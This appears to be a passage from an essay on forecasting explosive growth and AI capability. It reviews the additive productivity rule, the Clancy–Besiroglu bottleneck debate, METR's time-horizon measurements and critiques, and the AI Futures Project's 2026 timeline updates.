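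They then compared ten-year forecasts using data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the additive rule a 10% chance of being the better one, and the data raised this to nearly 100%. The additive rule also forecast better in most of the 23 countries they studied. It even fit Taiwan's "miracle" years, although the evidence for China was ambiguous. They acknowledge that curves that bend upwards more gently than an exponential could fit as well. In a later version, Jones and colleagues make their firmest claim only for the United States and describe the international data as consistent with it.

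Constant additions to productivity correspond to a scale effect B of −1 in the growth equation that Roodman uses, so productivity's percentage growth slows forever. This counts against both the usual forecast of steady growth and forecasts of explosive growth. If productivity kept rising by 0.025 a year, its growth rate would fall from a little over 0.8% today to about 0.5% in 2100.

However, the rule does not hold over longer periods. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that Philippon has to let the yearly addition jump around 1650, 1830 and 1933. The last two dates roughly match the spread of railways and of electric power in factories. AI could cause another jump, but the rule can't be used to predict whether it will.

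The US precedent suggests a remarkable boom in productivity, but far from an explosion. The amount added to US productivity each year rose about 3.5-fold after 1930. The same jump today would raise productivity growth from 0.8% to about 3%, after which the growth rate would start to decline again.

In *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, the economist David Weil objects that there is no reason to expect the pace of invention to stay fixed, since it depends on how hard the problems are and how much research people do. This is the main limit on what the additive rule can show about AI, because the rule describes an economy in which people did the research, while Davidson's argument is about what happens when machines do it.

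### Clancy and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu debated whether explosive growth would follow if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as economic growth per person of at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Ten years at that rate would bring as much progress as 90 ordinary years. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10–20%.

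Besiroglu argued, much as Davidson does, that AI would let the number of workers and inventors grow with output again. Clancy answered that people have been handing tasks to machines for more than a century without growth speeding up. He explained this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing something takes many tasks and none can be skipped. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees people to work on the rest, but each task also needs 1% more work because invention gets harder. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2%.

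In that model, tenfold faster progress requires machines to do 90% of the tasks. To keep up that pace for a decade, machines would need to do about 96% of the tasks by the end, because ten years at that rate would increase the difficulty of invention by as much as a century of ordinary progress.

Besiroglu thought this far too strict. Abundant machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, and AI workers are programs on chips, so people can quickly add more of them by spending money. He estimated that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if humans still did a quarter of all tasks. The formula from the ten-task example supports his estimate, giving a 16-fold rise. With that formula, progress becomes ten times faster only if machines do 68% of the tasks at first and 81% after a decade. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of the elasticity of substitution, which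 Nordhaus could not determine precisely.

They also disagreed about speed. Besiroglu said that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and forced expensive changes elsewhere, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. He pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade. He called this a 100-million-fold increase, but doubling at that rate gives about a million-fold. Clancy replied that the extra computing power had not sped up the economy so far.

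Clancy's own explanation was "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Some jobs leave no written record that an AI could learn from. Regulators have to approve new medicines and aircraft, and audiences still pay to see human performers. Some work, such as advertising by rival companies, mostly cancels out. Where there are no bottlenecks, AI may make a product so cheap that it makes up very little of total output.

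Besiroglu answered many of these points one by one. He argued that engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that the enormous profits at stake would push governments to change their rules. Clancy accepted that no single bottleneck would be enough but thought that together they would be. He also noted that each of Besiroglu's solutions was speculative. This seems fair, although Clancy's list is speculative too, and many small obstacles would matter much less if AI were good at removing them.

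Clancy suggested that they meet again once output per person has tripled. That would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with Clancy about what sets the pace. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. Unlike Clancy, they treat the bottlenecks mainly as problems to work on. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they ask whether regulators could speed them up, for example by accepting computer simulations.

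They also report that AI systems still can't do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading systems wrote. If that remains true, some tasks in invention will still require people, and those tasks matter most in Clancy's model.

### The economy in 2026

Investment in AI is the most unusual figure so far. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The spending shows that managers expect a boom, but it can't show that they are right. Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not AI later raises productivity.

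World output is still growing at an ordinary rate of about 3% a year, and the evidence on productivity is disputed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a productivity revival in early 2026 and credited AI with part of it. Fortune (2026) reports that he had found a small group of heavy users who finish in hours what used to take weeks. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of working hours that involved generative AI at only 5.7% in mid-2025. Even if AI made those hours 30% more productive, total productivity would rise by 1.7%. July figures from the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs showed no break in productivity growth.

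These figures don't yet show which view is right. Besiroglu expects an explosion only after AI has taken over most tasks, so he, Clancy, and Kapoor and colleagues would all predict ordinary growth in 2026. A moderate rise in growth would be little help either. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and forecast 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. Growth of that size would fit both their forecast and the early years of an explosion.

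One of the Stanford lab's measures comes closer to testing Davidson's loop. It traces the price of electronic goods back through the whole supply chain and calculates what share goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly.

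## Extrapolating the recent progress of AI systems

Economic data respond slowly to new technology, so many forecasters now look directly at what AI systems can do. They extend trends of a few years instead of centuries or millennia. The data are better, and the forecasts can be proved wrong within months. The length of task that the best AI systems can complete rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, about as many as world output went through between 10,000 BCE and 2019 in Roodman's series. But the doublings in task length all come from one industry during one spending boom, so they are still a single case.

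Forecasters measured AI progress by computing power because scores on ordinary tests were little use for extrapolation. As *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, nobody has yet written tests that would challenge the systems of 2035, so there is no score to forecast.

### Cotra's forecast from computing power

In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when a developer could afford it. Her estimates ranged from the 10^24 calculations in a human brain's lifetime of learning to the 10^41 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed. She then projected cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

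Nobody can check those dates yet, but the computation needed for a given ability appears to have fallen much faster than Cotra assumed. She expected it to halve every two or three years. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain, which means a halving every 4.6 months, at least five times as fast. Kaplan of Anthropic reported that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 operations in training. That is within a factor of 100 of the brain's lifetime figure, a comparison that Cotra gave only 5% of the weight. These models have not transformed the economy, but they do far more than her weights suggested for so little computation. More computation did bring more ability, as she assumed, but her main error made the dates too late.

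### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a more direct measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, nearly all in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. A typical eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times as fast.

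Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks while being timed, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fit a curve to the results:

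success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. For example, a system with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

An AI with a one-hour horizon usually takes much less than an hour to do tasks that take people an hour, but people can't rely on it to succeed. In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%.

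From GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days).

### The trend and its record

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The table extends two trends from that point, one with the 207-day doubling time and one with the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found when they used only models from 2024.

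| Date | Measured horizon | 207-day trend | 143-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 5 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 12 hours | 2.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| November 2026 (best public models, new tasks) | up to 27 hours | 7.7 hours | 19 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the last measurement, which is more than three times what the paper's main trend implies. The gap is smaller if the extrapolation starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, which gives 13 hours on the slower trend and 31 hours on the faster one.

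The faster trend was much more accurate from either starting point, and Kwa and colleagues had warned that progress might have sped up since 2024. Roodman's model erred in the opposite direction and overpredicted world growth. In both cases, the most recent data were a better guide than the long-run trend.

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had reported the same rate earlier in 2026. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of companies' computing power that its share could no longer grow quickly. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet.

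Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours. The date at which AI reaches that length depends on the starting point and on the doubling time:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 3.6 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in March 2025 | 7.4 | June 2027 | July 2029 |
| 27 hours in November 2026 | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |

The 2025 paper's own range was mid-2028 to mid-2031. All these dates are for 50% success. If the horizon at 80% success is still about five times shorter, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success eight months later on the fast trend and 16 months later on the slow one. The starting level matters less than the growth rate. If the true horizon today were half of 27 hours, each date in the bottom row would be one doubling time later.

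### What the measurements leave out

METR has had to replace its tasks as they became too easy for AI systems. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer ones in January 2026. METR did not rerun the pre-2023 models, but when it combined their old scores with the new ones, the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

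Even the longer set was soon too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too conservative, but METR's November figure was close to it.

Calculating the doubling time from the February and November figures gives about eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. Progress may have slowed, but the tasks changed between the two measurements and the February figure is very uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the same calculation gives four months. Doubling times are much more reliable when all the models have attempted the same tasks.

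The choice of tasks also limits what can be concluded from a time horizon. Software must be able to score the tasks, which favours work with a clear goal. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for today's longer tasks, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take someone who knew the project 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

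METR's November update included work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's researchers found useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at hard-to-score work, but there is no comparable time horizon to extrapolate for it.

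Outside statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Task length is thus an uneven measure of difficulty, which is Lewis's complaint about every measure of AI ability. The best models passed 30 minutes before 2025, so this flat stretch makes the earlier growth look less impressive but can't explain the rapid growth since then.

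*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on the human timings, which rest on few attempts and leave out people who failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the timings could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. One untested problem is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

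Many uses of AI need far more than 50% reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a human would take. If so, an AI that completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time would complete tasks of about nine hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time.

The sharpest criticism compares the tests with work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted scores on Epoch AI's index of AI ability into METR-style time horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes.

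Critics replied that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's other results support the last point. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. If they complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take around three hours, task length has little effect on success. Many failures probably have other causes, such as vague or impossible requests. OpenAI's horizon at 50% success would be roughly two hours. That is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, so Naam is right that test results overstate what AI can do in everyday research, though by less than his headline figures suggest.

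### How often trends break

All these dates assume that the trend continues. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for sudden jumps in 38 past trends, mostly in technology. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The atomic bomb, for example, brought several thousand years' worth of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a similar jump in the speed of messages across the ocean.

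Large jumps of this kind happened about once per thousand years of trend, and jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress happened about once per fifty. Over a five-year forecast, these rates give about a 0.5% chance of a large jump and about a 10% chance of any jump of at least ten years. The true rates should be lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps.

These rates are less reassuring for AI than they seem, because the smallest jump in the survey is equal to ten years of progress. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, a rise of more than 100,000-fold. A single new model could multiply the best time horizon by a thousand and still fall short of that.

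Forecasts for AI have gone wrong because the growth rate changed, and counting jumps doesn't capture such changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures fits two separate trends, in which models that reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Growth could slow again, for instance, if companies ran short of money for computing power, or speed up if AI took over more of the research.

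### How the AI Futures Project sets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses such trends to predict when particular kinds of AI will arrive. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

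The AI Futures Project started from METR's trend, chose a time horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, and estimated when AI would reach it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for such an AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 as the group shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether doubling times will keep getting shorter. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, a finite-time singularity like the one in the 1960 population formula. Because of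 these weaknesses, the group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

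They then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
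| Extend the research speed-up that each gain in general ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with today's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this AI to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029, so his date is now about a year earlier. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

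The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use information about the same company. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. The February date is the least convincing. The group got it by keeping only the runs that matched an outcome its model had given a very low probability, then using those runs to predict what came next. Such an unlikely outcome may mean that the model is wrong, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge.

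The acceleration at Anthropic is still important evidence, because it concerns research at a working company rather than performance on tests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. If more AI labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power can't be as severe a limit as some economists believed. The limit could still become that severe as AI labour grows further.

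### From passing tests to transforming the world

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons can show when AI will complete month-long software projects, but not when it will become transformative. By Cotra's definition, transformative AI would multiply the growth rate of world output by ten, and nobody has shown what time horizon that requires. Horizons have risen about 27-fold since March 2025, but world output is still growing at an ordinary rate.

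Part of the gap is that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that test scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes tracking the automation itself.

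Another way to measure the gap is to count discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. People were finding security flaws in software much faster, and mathematical results somewhat faster. They were not improving the best known solutions to optimization problems dramatically faster.

That last finding is surprising, because in METR's November tests AI usually matched or beat skilled people at optimization. AI companies may be keeping their discoveries private, and three more months of progress separate the two reports. But the tests also set a lower standard. To pass one, an AI has to do as well as a skilled person given a few hours or days, whereas a discovery has to beat everything already published.
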